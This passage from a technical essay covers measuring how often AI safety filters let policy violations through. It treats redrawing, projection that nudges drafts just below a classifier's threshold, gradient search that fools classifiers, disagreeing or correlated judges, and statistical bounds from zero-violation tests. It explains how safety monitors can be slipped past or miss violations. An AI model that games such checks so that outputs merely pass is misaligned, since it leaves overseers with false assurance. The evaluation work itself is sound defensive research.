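The 0.56% figure for redrawing assumes that every prompt produces a violating draft 10% of the time. Suppose instead that a tenth of prompts are like the one in the earlier example, where 99% of drafts broke the policy and redrawing released a violation about 83% of the time. If the other prompts almost never produce violations, the average is still about 10%, and refusing still releases a violation on about 0.5% of requests, but redrawing without limit now releases one on about 8%. Even with a cap of ten attempts, the rate is nearly 4% if the classifier errs independently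 on each draft.

Changing a violating draft just enough to pass the classifier creates a kind of output that the developer's measurements never covered. In the same 1,000 drafts, the classifier misses 5 violating ones and catches 95. If projection alters those 95 and a hypothetical fifth of the results still break the policy, the system releases 19 more violations, and the residual rate rises from 0.5% to 2.4%. The real fraction depends on the projection and the policy, and a developer can't derive it from the 5% miss rate.

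Because strict projection stops at the threshold, it can leave many violations even if the classifier's scores are reliable. Suppose the scores match real frequencies, so that a quarter of the texts scoring 0.25 are toxic. With a threshold of 0.25, almost a quarter of the texts that projection moves to just below the threshold would then be toxic. In the toxicity test, about 321 of 1,000 unprojected texts exceeded 0.25. If projection had left all of those just below the threshold, around 80 would still be toxic. The actual number could well be lower, because swapping a single word may take the score far below the threshold. It could also be higher, because scores that match real frequencies on ordinary text may not do so on text that a search has changed to lower its score.

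Ball and Haupt argue that a generator that learns to avoid its filter drifts toward outputs near the threshold, where small classifier errors cause more misses and more false blocks. They instead reward the generator for outputs that score far from the threshold on either side, since the filter can easily reject a clearly unsafe output. GPT-4.1, which was not used in the filter or the training, judged the outputs that the filtered systems released. Average harmfulness fell for all four models tested (from 0.19 to 0.04 for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters), and helpfulness changed little.

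The result is consistent with the argument but doesn't quite test it. The comparison was with the original models rather than with models trained to avoid the filter, and it measured average harmfulness, not the miss rate near the threshold. The result also concerns fine-tuning, and a projection that moves each draft to the edge of C may behave differently.

A gradient search can lower the classifier's score without improving the output, because it can reach inputs unlike the natural examples the classifier learned from. Kumar and colleagues saw this in preliminary experiments. Language models represent each word as a list of numbers, and when the search could change these numbers freely, most of the solutions it rated best were garbled text. The researchers therefore replaced each list with that of the nearest real word after every step. This rules out inputs that correspond to no text,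 but the search can still find odd combinations of real words that the classifier misjudges.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification*, found a wide gap between an internal safety signal and actual behaviour. They studied LlavaGuard, a safety model that takes images and text, and looked for harm that arises only from the combination of the two. A classifier applied to the model's internal activations gave harmful examples an average probability of 87.3% of being this kind of harm. When the researchers deleted 5% of a set of selected features from the activations, the probability fell to 0.0%.

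Park and colleagues next removed selected features while the model was writing answers, and had two outside models judge 200 of the answers. GPT-5.2 rated 92.0% unsafe, down from 95.5% without the edit, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated 83.5% unsafe, down from 91.0%. They warn against comparing these figures directly with the internal score's drop to zero under the earlier edit, because the edit during writing was weaker and the model could compensate for it in later words. The result is still relevant to a developer who edits a system until an internal score reaches zero, because the outside judges found only a modest improvement under the version of the edit that could run in a deployed system.

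None of these experiments compares the miss rate on corrected outputs with the miss rate on untouched ones. A developer needs that comparison, and it isn't hard to make. The system records which outputs it corrects, people judge a sample from each group, and the developer compares the two miss rates.

### When two scorers disagree

Adding an outside scorer often produces a disagreement, and the developer then has to find out what it is about. Kil, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ASCG*, provide an instructive case. Their method steers an image generator away from nudity by following a classifier while the image forms. They evaluated it with NudeNet, a widely used nudity detector, and with Qwen3-VL, a general model that can describe and judge images. Neither is the classifier that does the steering. These are the results on one set of prompts designed to provoke nude images:

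| Scorer and category | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| NudeNet: flagged | 64.1% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3-VL: full nudity | 43.0% | 9.9% |
| Qwen3-VL: full or partial nudity | 76.8% | 57.8% |

According to NudeNet, steering made matters slightly worse. According to Qwen3-VL, it removed more than three quarters of the fully nude images.

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a violation. NudeNet sometimes flags swimwear and sports clothes, while Kil and colleagues count partial nudity as a success. Someone running an image service for children would draw the line elsewhere. But the different categories can't explain all of the disagreement, because Qwen3-VL's combined count of full and partial nudity also fell while NudeNet's figure rose. At least one scorer must be making errors that depend on whether the image has been steered.

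Kil and colleagues argue that Qwen3-VL is closer to human judgement and support this with example images. They may be right, but their method also looks better under that judge. Human labels for a few hundred of the disputed images would be stronger evidence than the examples.

For RECE, another method in the same evaluation, whether the result was zero depended on the scorer. On a different set of prompts, Qwen3-VL found full nudity in 0.0% of RECE's images, while NudeNet flagged 11.4%. Qwen3-VL also judged 45.6% of the images irrelevant to the prompt. Much of the apparent safety came from images that no longer showed what the user had asked for, which a detector that only checks for nudity can't distinguish from successful corrections.

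Judges of the same general type can differ too. In the LlavaGuard experiment, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the same 200 edited answers, and their totals differed by 17, so they must have disagreed on at least 17 answers.

### Why agreement between related scorers is weak evidence

When two scorers both find no violations in a set of outputs, the second result adds evidence only to the extent that the scorers make different errors. Suppose each detects 80% of violations. If their errors are independent, only 4% of violations will get past both. If the second scorer is a slightly altered copy of the first, close to 20% will, about as many as would get past the first alone.

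Any violation that remains after filtering is one the filter's classifier missed. A scorer that catches 95% of violations in general could catch almost none of these if it learned from the same examples as the filter.

Kumar and colleagues measured the effect of shared training data in a test where the generator had to write positive text. One version of their constraint classifier was trained on movie reviews. An outside scorer trained on the same reviews counted 84.6% of the outputs as positive, while one trained on Yelp reviews of businesses counted 77.5%. Four other methods trained on the movie reviews had gaps of 2.7 to 7.8 percentage points. On text from the uncontrolled model, the movie-review scorer's count was one point lower than the Yelp scorer's, so it didn't simply rate more text as positive in general. The sample was small, with 300 outputs per method, but the gap went the same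 way for all five methods trained on movie reviews.

Classifiers with different designs can still make the same errors. Sandoval and Topcu added a clause to their policy that prohibits an assistant from agreeing to help with a harmful request, even if the answer contains nothing harmful. Llama-Guard-3 generates its verdict as text and Beaver computes a single number, but their developers had trained both only on categories of harmful content. On one dataset, both detected violations of the new clause about twelve percentage points less often than the violations they had been trained to recognise. WildGuard, whose training did cover such agreement, detected 91% of violations of the clause. If a developer had filtered with Llama-Guard-3 and checked with Beaver, both would have been more likely to miss this kind of violation.

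### How to obtain an independent score

The written policy has to settle borderline cases before anyone sees the results. Otherwise a dispute like the one over swimwear comes up during scoring, when the developer already knows which answer gives the lower violation count.

The next choice is an automatic scorer for large samples. It should be trained on different examples from the filter's, labeled by different people, and preferably built by a different developer. It should not be used to train the generator, set the threshold or choose between versions of the system. Each time a developer picks the version that a judge scores highest, the judge functions a little more like part of the filter.

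The experiments on verdict correction illustrate this risk. Sandoval and Topcu trained their probes on GPT-5-Nano's judgements, then compared the corrected verdicts with human labels. In two of the six combinations, the original classifier had agreed with the human labels more often than GPT-5-Nano did, and the correction lowered its agreement toward GPT-5-Nano's level.

An automatic judge also raises too many false alarms to measure a small violation rate on its own. GPT-5-Nano disagreed with the human labels on about 8% of items in one dataset and 7% in the other. Even a judge that flags 2% of compliant texts would raise about 20 false alarms in 1,000 outputs, while the redrawing system in the first example leaves about 6 real violations. People therefore have to read whatever the judge flags. If such a judge flags nothing in 1,000 outputs, the developer should first suspect a fault in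 the test.

Human reviewers shouldn't know which system produced a text, what score the filter gave it, or whether projection altered it. Mixing in some unfiltered outputs helps hide the source and lets the developer check whether reviewers find violations where they are common. Two people should judge each output separately, and a third should settle disagreements. The developer can use the rate at which the first two disagree to assess how clear the policy is.

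The developer can measure how many violations the reviewers and the automatic judge miss by hiding outputs known to break the policy among the released outputs and counting how many each scorer finds. If reviewers find 40 of 50, their sensitivity on this material is about 80%. In the example with 100 outputs, a sensitivity of 80% raises the chance of seeing no violation from 57% to 64%. Any bound calculated from a zero count has to account for the scorer's sensitivity.

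The result depends largely on which violations are planted. Reviewers will find nearly every blatant insult, but a working filter rarely lets those through. The most useful plants are violations that the filter's classifier has accepted, such as misses from earlier versions or corrected drafts that several people have judged still in breach. The number of plants also matters. Someone who meets a violation every few pages will probably read more carefully than someone who meets one in a thousand pages, so a heavily seeded sample can overstate reviewers' sensitivity in an ordinary review.

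The developer should review extra outputs where the classifier is most likely to be wrong, such as those just within the threshold and those that projection has altered. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 released outputs fall into this group. Reviewers read 500 of them and 500 of the others, and find 20 violations in the first sample and none in the second. At that rate, the group contains about 80 violations, or 0.08% of all released outputs, plus any among the others that the second sample was too small to reveal. Pooling the samples would give 20 in 1,000, or 2%, which is 25 times too high because half the reviewed outputs came from the group most likely to contain violations. A random sample of 1,000 outputs would include only about 20 from that group, and would contain no violations about 45% of the time.

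## Calculating the failure rate that a zero count leaves possible

Suppose reviewers read 1,000 released outputs, chosen at random, and find no policy violations. A system that breaks the policy once in 500 outputs would pass this test 14% of the time, so the clean result doesn't show that the violation rate is zero. An upper confidence bound gives the rate above which a clean result would be implausible.

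### From a zero count to an upper bound

Let p be the probability that a trial ends in a violation. If the trials are independent and p is the same for all of them, the probability that n trials all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. (Near-duplicate prompts break the independence assumption, and if the test inputs differ from those in real use, p is not the rate that users will meet.) The bound is the value of p at which a clean result would be only 5% likely:

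(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 1,000 clean trials this gives 0.299%, so the test does not rule out a system that would release nearly 3,000 violations in every million outputs.

The formula is a special case of the exact bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. For k violations in n trials, their upper bound is the value of p that gives a 5% chance of k or fewer violations. One violation in 1,000 trials gives a bound of about 0.47%, and two give 0.63%. A developer who finds a single violation can therefore make a claim only slightly weaker than that of a developer who finds none, and also has an example to learn from.

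The rule of three is a shortcut for the zero case. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularised the rule among doctors in 1983, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells one of their examples. A contrast agent used in X-ray imaging causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in its first 167 patients. The rule gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, which is 12 times the old agent's known risk, so the absence of reactions is no reason to think the new agent safer.

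*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30. In smaller samples, the rule somewhat overstates the bound. For 20 trials, it gives 15%, while the exact figure is 13.9%.

| Clean trials | Exact 95% bound | Rule of three | Violations per million outputs at the 95% bound | Exact 99% bound |
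|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 29,513 | 4.50% |
| 300 | 0.994% | 1% | 9,936 | 1.52% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% | 2,991 | 0.459% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% | 998 | 0.153% |
| 10,000 | 0.0300% | 0.03% | 300 | 0.0460% |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% | 0.003% | 30 | 0.0046% |

A bound ten times lower takes ten times as many trials. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% for the same bound takes only about 50% more trials.

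Statistical software may report a different upper bound for the same data. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, but when the count is zero, the lower end is zero and cannot be too high. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains that the upper end therefore has 97.5% confidence. For 1,000 clean trials, the upper end is 0.368%. Anyone comparing two developers' bounds has to check that both used the same convention.

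### What 95% confidence means

The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct bound. If a system's true rate is 0.299% or higher, a test of 1,000 outputs will come out clean, and the bound will be false, at most 5% of the time. This does not mean that a particular system with a clean result has a 95% chance of a rate below 0.299%. Suppose a company tests 1,000 versions of a filter on 1,000 outputs each, and every version has a true rate of 0.4%. About 18 versions will come out clean, and the bound will be wrong for all 18. If every version had a rate of 0.1%, the bound would be right every time. The proportion of clean results that give a false bound therefore depends on the true rates of the systems tested, which the formula does not take into account.

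The bound is also not an estimate of the rate. The rate that best fits a clean result is zero, and 0.299% is the highest rate that the test does not reject. Winkler and colleagues became interested in the problem when Smith's newborn daughter tested positive in a screening programme for a disorder that affects about one child in 250,000. She was the first baby to test positive, after about 13,000 correct negatives, and the chance that she was ill depended on how often the test gave false positives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the false-positive rate, a choice meant to be cautious, made the illness look less likely: her chance of having it was about 2%, compared with about 5% using an average that also took account of expert opinion about the test.

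A developer can make the same mistake when comparing filters. If the test of the old filter found no violations, using 0.299% as its violation rate would exaggerate any improvement in the new one.

### Correcting for violations the scorer misses

The calculation so far assumes that reviewers notice every violation. If they notice a share s, a trial produces a *detected* violation with probability s·p, and the clean result bounds that product:

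s·p ≤ 0.299%, so p ≤ 0.299% / s

With a sensitivity of 0.85 the bound becomes 0.35%, and with 0.54 it becomes 0.55%. False alarms need no separate correction because they would only have made a zero count less likely.

If human reviewers dismiss every flag from an automatic judge as harmless, the count is zero, but a violation would have been counted only if both the judge and the reviewers recognised it. If the judge flags 85% of violations and the reviewers confirm 80% of those, the combined sensitivity is 0.68 and the bound is 0.44%.

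The standard correction for an unreliable judge is of little use here. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the relation behind it, which in this notation is

observed rate = s·p + f·(1 − p)

where f is the share of compliant outputs that the judge wrongly flags. Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate, (observed rate − f) / (s − f). If the judge flags nothing and f is zero, the estimate is zero whatever the sensitivity, and if f is above zero, it is negative. The correction has to go into the bound instead.

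*Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that a language-model judge found a 0% defect rate in a batch of work by AI transaction agents, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The paper concludes that a judge's 0% rate cannot bound the true rate without independent human data. This is right, because calculating the bound requires a value for s, which only labelled violations can provide.

Even a measured sensitivity may not carry over to new material. In an earlier comparison, this judge had recognised about a fifth of the defect patterns. A judge with a 20% chance of catching each individual defect, independently of the others, would miss all 23 defects in this batch only 0.6% of the time. Recognising patterns is not the same as catching individual defects, as the paper acknowledges, but probably either the judge was much less sensitive on this batch or its misses had a common cause.

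Sensitivity is itself an estimate, and a rough one if the developer planted few violations. A simple way to allow for this is to split the 5% risk of error in half. The developer takes a 97.5% upper bound on the rate of detected violations, which is 0.368% for 1,000 clean trials, and divides it by a 97.5% lower bound on the sensitivity:

| Planted violations found | Estimated sensitivity | Lower bound on sensitivity | Bound if the estimate were exact | Bound allowing for uncertainty |
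|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 of 200 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.35% | 0.46% |
| 17 of 20 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.35% | 0.59% |
| 27 of 50 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.55% | 0.94% |

This method is slightly too cautious, but it is easy to check. Resampling, a common alternative, doesn't work when the count is zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses resampling to estimate how often pairs of reviewers' comments make similar points. In each of 10,000 rounds, it redraws the data, redraws the judge's sensitivity around the measured 61 in 70, and applies the correction. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. This works when the judge has detected at least one case, but every resample of a test with no detected violations also has none, so the interval would contain only zero.

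*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when s is not much larger than f, because it then divides by a number close to zero. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes narrowing the interval by dividing the human labelling adaptively between the two kinds of example. For a clean test, all the labels should go to known violations, because the bound does not depend on f.

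### The chance that the next outputs are clean

A developer about to release a system may care less about p than about whether the next 10,000 outputs will be clean. Answering that takes a prior, a statement of how likely each value of p was before the test. The simplest is the uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n clean trials, Bayes' rule changes its density to (n + 1)(1 − p)^n, which concentrates near zero. Averaging the chance of m further clean trials, (1 − p)^m, over this density gives

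∫ (1 − p)^m · (n + 1)(1 − p)^n dp = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. After 1,000 clean outputs, the chance that the next one is clean is 99.9%. The chance that the next 1,000 are all clean is 1,001/2,001, almost exactly one half. For the next 10,000 it is 9%, and for the next million, 0.1%. A clean test therefore justifies no more than an even bet on another clean test of the same length.

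The same uniform prior gives a 95% probability that p is below about 3/(n + 1), so the rule of three barely changes. Here "95% probability" is the right phrase, but only for someone who accepts the prior, which Winkler and colleagues find implausible. Before any patient had received the new contrast agent, this prior would have given even odds that the agent harms more than half of patients. Winkler and colleagues suggest a prior with an average risk equal to the old agent's and a 95% chance that the risk is below five times that average. After 167 patients without a reaction, their prior gives a 95% probability that the risk is below 0.11%, compared with 1.8% under the rule of three.

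Nearly all of this sixteenfold reduction comes from the prior. The prior is weak in that it counts for no more than 28 patients' worth of data, but it puts most of its weight extremely close to zero, and 167 patients are too few to test that. Winkler and colleagues show how strongly the answer depends on the prior, yet they still prefer one that reflects actual beliefs to a uniform one. That preference is reasonable for a doctor choosing between two drugs. It is less persuasive when a filter's developer chooses the prior and an outside reviewer has to accept it.

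### Why testing alone cannot establish very low rates

Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants faced this problem long before developers of language models did. Critical equipment in civil aircraft was usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how far a test without failures could help show that a system meets this requirement. Under their version of an ignorance prior, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of surviving another t hours, which is the continuous form of the formula above. An engineer would therefore need to observe a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years, to have even odds of another billion.

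In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) reached the same conclusion with classical statistics. For software that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights, they calculated that a single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

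They also examined whether fixing bugs could shorten the process. They fitted a trend to the failure rates of six experimental programs as programmers removed bugs one by one, and assumed that the trend would continue. Finding only the last bug that had to be removed to meet the requirement would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, because the remaining bugs hardly ever cause a failure.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but that a tester can run quickly. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, they calculate that the test would be expected to take 16 days. Text generators partly fit this description, since a developer can run millions of prompts in parallel. But somebody has to decide whether each output breaks the policy. Showing with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below one in a million takes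 about 3 million outputs with no violations, which would take 50,000 hours to read at a minute each.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noticed the same shift in their own field. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, and the doubt was now whether people could trust the test oracle, their term for whatever judges the results. They also objected to other writers crediting them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had argued only that each kind of evidence can support claims up to some limit, which depends on the system and the budget.

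### What earlier evidence can add

In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini did not rule out good grounds for believing in a very low failure rate, but they argued that those grounds must come mostly from outside the test. One of several candidates they considered is the development method's record. If a method has produced a good system n times out of n, and the assessor started out knowing nothing about its success rate, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 90% after eight successes. That helps, but it falls far short of the confidence needed to claim a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

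Later researchers have tried to use such evidence without letting the assessor assume the conclusion. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, ask the assessor only for beliefs that the evidence supports, such as the probability that the failure rate lies in each of three ranges. Many priors are consistent with those beliefs, and the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic prediction. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) applies a similar worst-case calculation to confidence in a bound.

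This caution greatly increases the number of clean demands needed. Under a uniform prior, 4,602 clean demands give 99% confidence that the next 46 will also succeed. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rate, and assumes the worst within each, the same claim requires about 39,000 to 47,000 clean demands, depending on where the ranges begin and end.

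A belief that the filter may have no faults at all has the largest effect on the result. Suppose an assessor gives even odds that the filter's violation rate is exactly zero. If the other half of the probability is spread evenly over all possible rates, 1,000 clean trials raise the probability of a zero rate to 99.9%. Under the worst-case method, the same trials barely raise it, because the other half may be concentrated at a rate such as one in 125,000. A filter with that rate would pass 1,000 trials 99% of the time but almost certainly produce a violation within a million outputs. The chance of a million clean outputs therefore stays close to 50%, as it was before the test.

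If a program caps daily payments by adding them up, an assessor might defend a high prior probability that it is perfect with a proof or a careful reading of the code. Hardly anyone could defend such a prior for a learned toxicity classifier, since its developers usually know that it misses some violations. They can instead offer other evidence about the failure rate, such as a measured miss rate on the outputs that the filter corrects.

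### When a clean result is strong evidence

None of this makes a test of a few hundred prompts worthless, and Kaur argues that the opposite view has gone too far. Her paper defines the evidential ceiling of a test as the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between two hypotheses, given a limit on the number of trials. For a clean result she compares a suspected rate p with half that rate. The odds shift toward the lower rate by a factor of

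[ (1 − p/2) / (1 − p) ]^n

AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If someone thinks a model's violation rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%, seeing no violations on all 520 prompts shifts the odds toward 0.5% by a factor of about 14, so they should now be 93% confident in that rate. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is only 1.3, and their confidence in the lower rate should rise from 50% to 56%.

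Halving is a demanding comparison. If the alternative to a 1% rate is a rate close to zero, the same clean run shifts the odds by a factor of about 186. A test of this size is a good way to discover that a filter has stopped working or that a whole kind of request gets past it. Kaur gives the number of clean trials needed for claims of different strength:

| Claim | Suspected rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
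|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds shift by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A system at this rate passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds shift by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds shift by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The factor needed for a decision depends on what is at stake. A regulator who starts with even odds, and considers releasing an unsafe system 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, should ask for a factor of 100. If the suspected violation rate is 1%, reaching that factor takes 915 prompts with no violations, a test that most developers can run.

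A test large enough to bound one system's failure rate can still be too small to show that one system fails less often than another. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, a developer needs about 3,679 prompts for each system.

Kaur also finds that at a suspected rate of 1%, a clean run of 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single observed violation, and describes the clean run as outweighing the violation. This is easy to misread, because at 1% both results favour the lower rate. A system with a 1% rate would produce about five violations in 520 prompts, so finding only one favours the lower rate by a factor of about 7. The two results conflict only when the suspected rate is below about 0.27%. The clean run remains the stronger evidence down to about 0.13%, and below that the single violation is stronger.

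The risk at low rates is that a bad system passes. Kaur calls this false certification, and it is simply (1 − p)^n, the chance that a system with true rate p produces a clean run:

| True rate | 250 prompts | 520 | 2,100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | <0.1% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | <0.1% |
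| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A system that breaks the policy once in 1,000 outputs would pass a 520-prompt test 59% of the time. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, and this system would pass a test of that size about one time in eight. If a developer can run at most 100,000 independent prompts, finding no violations cannot double the odds when the suspected rate is below about 0.0014%. For harms that rare, Kaur recommends looking for other kinds of evidence instead of building larger test sets.

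### Errors that make the bound too low

A developer can stop a test at any time without invalidating the upper bound on the failure rate, as long as the count is still zero and the calculation uses every trial so far. If the true rate is 0.3%, the bound can fall below it only if the first thousand or so trials were all clean, which has about a 5% chance of happening whatever the stopping rule.

The bound becomes less reliable if the developer changes the plan after seeing a violation. Suppose the target is a bound of 0.299%. The developer intends to run 1,000 trials but, if exactly one violation turns up, continues to about 1,586, where one violation gives the same bound. A system with a violation rate of 0.3% would then pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Running ten separate batches of 1,000 and reporting one with no violations is much worse, because the same system would produce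 at least one such batch 40% of the time. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* avoids this by fixing the unit of the test and its tolerance of 20% in advance.

A count of zero means very little if the developer fixed the failures and then ran the same prompts again. If 4 of 1,000 prompts led to violations, the developer might add rules to block those 4. The second run may then be clean because the system now handles those prompts, while similar requests still get through at the old rate. The fix can also cause new failures. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the damage from a bad fix has no upper limit, and that only a long run without failures can show that a fix was sound.

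Fresh prompts solve part of the problem, but restarting the count from zero, as if the earlier failure had never happened, is less cautious than it sounds. Salako and Muhammad cite Littlewood and Wright (1997), who recommend keeping the failure in the record and assuming that the fix made no difference. In the example where 4,602 clean demands were enough, one failure raises the required total to 9,229. Restarting would take at most 9,204 demands in total if no further failure occurred, even if the first failure came on demand 4,602.

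Pooling categories of harm can hide a category that was barely tested. Suppose the 1,000 prompts consist of 100 in each of ten categories. The bound of 0.299% applies to the equal mixture of all ten. Each category on its own has only 100 trials without a violation, so its bound is 2.95%. A category with only 10 prompts would have a bound of 26%, and a developer who quoted 0.299% for it would understate the bound by a factor of more than 80.

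The opposite mistake is to combine the separate bounds into an overall bound. Averaging the ten category bounds gives 2.95%, ten times the correct bound for the mixture, because it assumes that every category fails at the highest rate its bound allows. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* lists this compounding of pessimistic assumptions among the shortcomings of the rule of three. A developer who wants 95% confidence that all ten category bounds hold at once has to calculate each at 99.5% confidence, which raises each bound from 2.95% to 5.2%.

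## Deciding which uses the bound covers

The bound of 0.299% for 1,000 clean outputs holds only if the outputs are independent trials, and it applies only to inputs like those in the test. Developers can easily violate independence without noticing by sampling each prompt several times.

### What counts as one trial

Suppose a developer sends 100 prompts ten times each, and reviewers find no violations in the 1,000 outputs. If each prompt either always leads to a violation or never does, its ten outputs always agree, and nine of them add no information. The result is then 0 in 100, and the bound is 2.95%, not the 0.30% that 1,000 separate trials would give. All 1,000 outputs count as separate trials only if two outputs from the same prompt are no more alike than two from different prompts.

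Most tests fall somewhere in between. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, is 0 when outputs from one prompt are no more alike than any others and 1 when they always agree. Survey statisticians use it to calculate a design effect:

DEFF = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of outputs per prompt. Dividing the total number of outputs by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With ten outputs per prompt and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 1,000 outputs provide about as much information as 526 independent ones.

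It is tempting to put 526 into the exact formula, which gives a bound of 0.57%. Kaur advises against this, because the exact interval applies only to a whole number of independent trials, and the design effect corrects only the variance of an average. A bound from a zero count depends on something else, the chance that no output at all is a violation. A beta-binomial model calculates that chance directly. It gives each prompt its own violation rate, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1), and treats the outputs from one prompt as independent once that rate is fixed. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) uses the same model to predict how often repeated attempts at a question will succeed. If the average violation rate is p, the chance that one prompt gives m clean outputs is the product of

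1 − p·k / (k + j), for j = 0, 1, …, m − 1, where k = (1 − ρ)/ρ

Raising this to the 100th power gives the chance that none of the 100 prompts produces a violation. The bound is the value of p that makes that chance 5%.

| Correlation ρ | Effective sample size | Exact formula with that size | Beta-binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 0.022 | 835 | 0.36% | 0.33% |
| 0.1 | 526 | 0.57% | 0.43% |
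| 0.5 | 182 | 1.63% | 1.02% |
| 1 | 100 | 2.95% | 2.95% |

In this example the shortcut is too cautious, by more than half when ρ is 0.5.

A test with no violations can't be used to estimate ρ, because its outcomes don't vary. The developer has to estimate it from other data, such as violations among the unfiltered drafts. *RefusalBench* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.022 for refusals of biology prompts, which would barely change the bound. But that figure pools several models and describes refusals by generators. A classifier's misses may well cluster more tightly, since a classifier that misjudges one text will probably misjudge similar ones. A developer with no good estimate can use the number of prompts as the sample size, because the bound for 0 in 100 holds whatever the correlation.

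Different prompts can also be too similar to count separately. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and every output from them as one cluster, which reduces one of its measurements from 195 observations to 75 clusters. Many benchmark writers produce prompts from templates. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 within each template, the effective sample size is 29% of the number of prompts.

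Some tools that handle clusters well for ordinary scores do not suit a zero count. The software library *evalci* (2026) resamples whole clusters instead of single outputs, which fails on a zero count in the same way as ordinary resampling. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) groups prompts by meaning and starts from a uniform prior for each group. With 100 groups and ten clean outputs in each, that prior alone would put the estimated violation rate at 1 in 12, or 8.3%.

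Kaur finds that the unit of measurement is unclear in the model card Anthropic published for Claude 2 in 2023. The card reports that on 4 of 328 prompts, the model gave a response that scored as more harmful than a fixed refusal. That is a rate of 1.2% per prompt (95% interval 0.33% to 3.09%). But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of them were harmful. If all the harmful responses came from those four prompts, there were between 4 and 20 of them, so the rate per response was between 0.24% and 1.2%. A claim about deployment needs the rate per response, because responses are what users receive.

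If the card had reported zero, the ambiguity would have been harder to spot, because the counts of harmful prompts and harmful responses would both have been zero. But the bound would have been 0.91% for 328 prompts and 0.18% for 1,640 responses.

A trial can also include more than one prompt. When an expert attacks a system with a hundred messages and bases each on the last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over from the first.

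### Sampling the same prompt many times

Testing 1,000 different prompts gives a better bound on the average violation rate than sampling 100 prompts ten times each. Repeated sampling is useful for finding prompts that only occasionally lead to violations. If a prompt leads to a violation 5% of the time, a single sample will show no violation 95% of the time, but a user who presses "regenerate" 20 times has a 64% chance of seeing at least one.

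Such prompts are common with unfiltered models. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests. Each model responded to each request 20 times, at four temperatures (a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words). Another language model labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the overall result 92.5% of the time.

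Part of this variation came from the judge. Even at temperature zero, where a model should always choose the most likely word, 5% to 12% of the requests' labels changed. For one model, Larsen attributes at least 9 of the 81 changes at that temperature to the judge alone. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, perhaps because it is less clear whether a model should refuse them.

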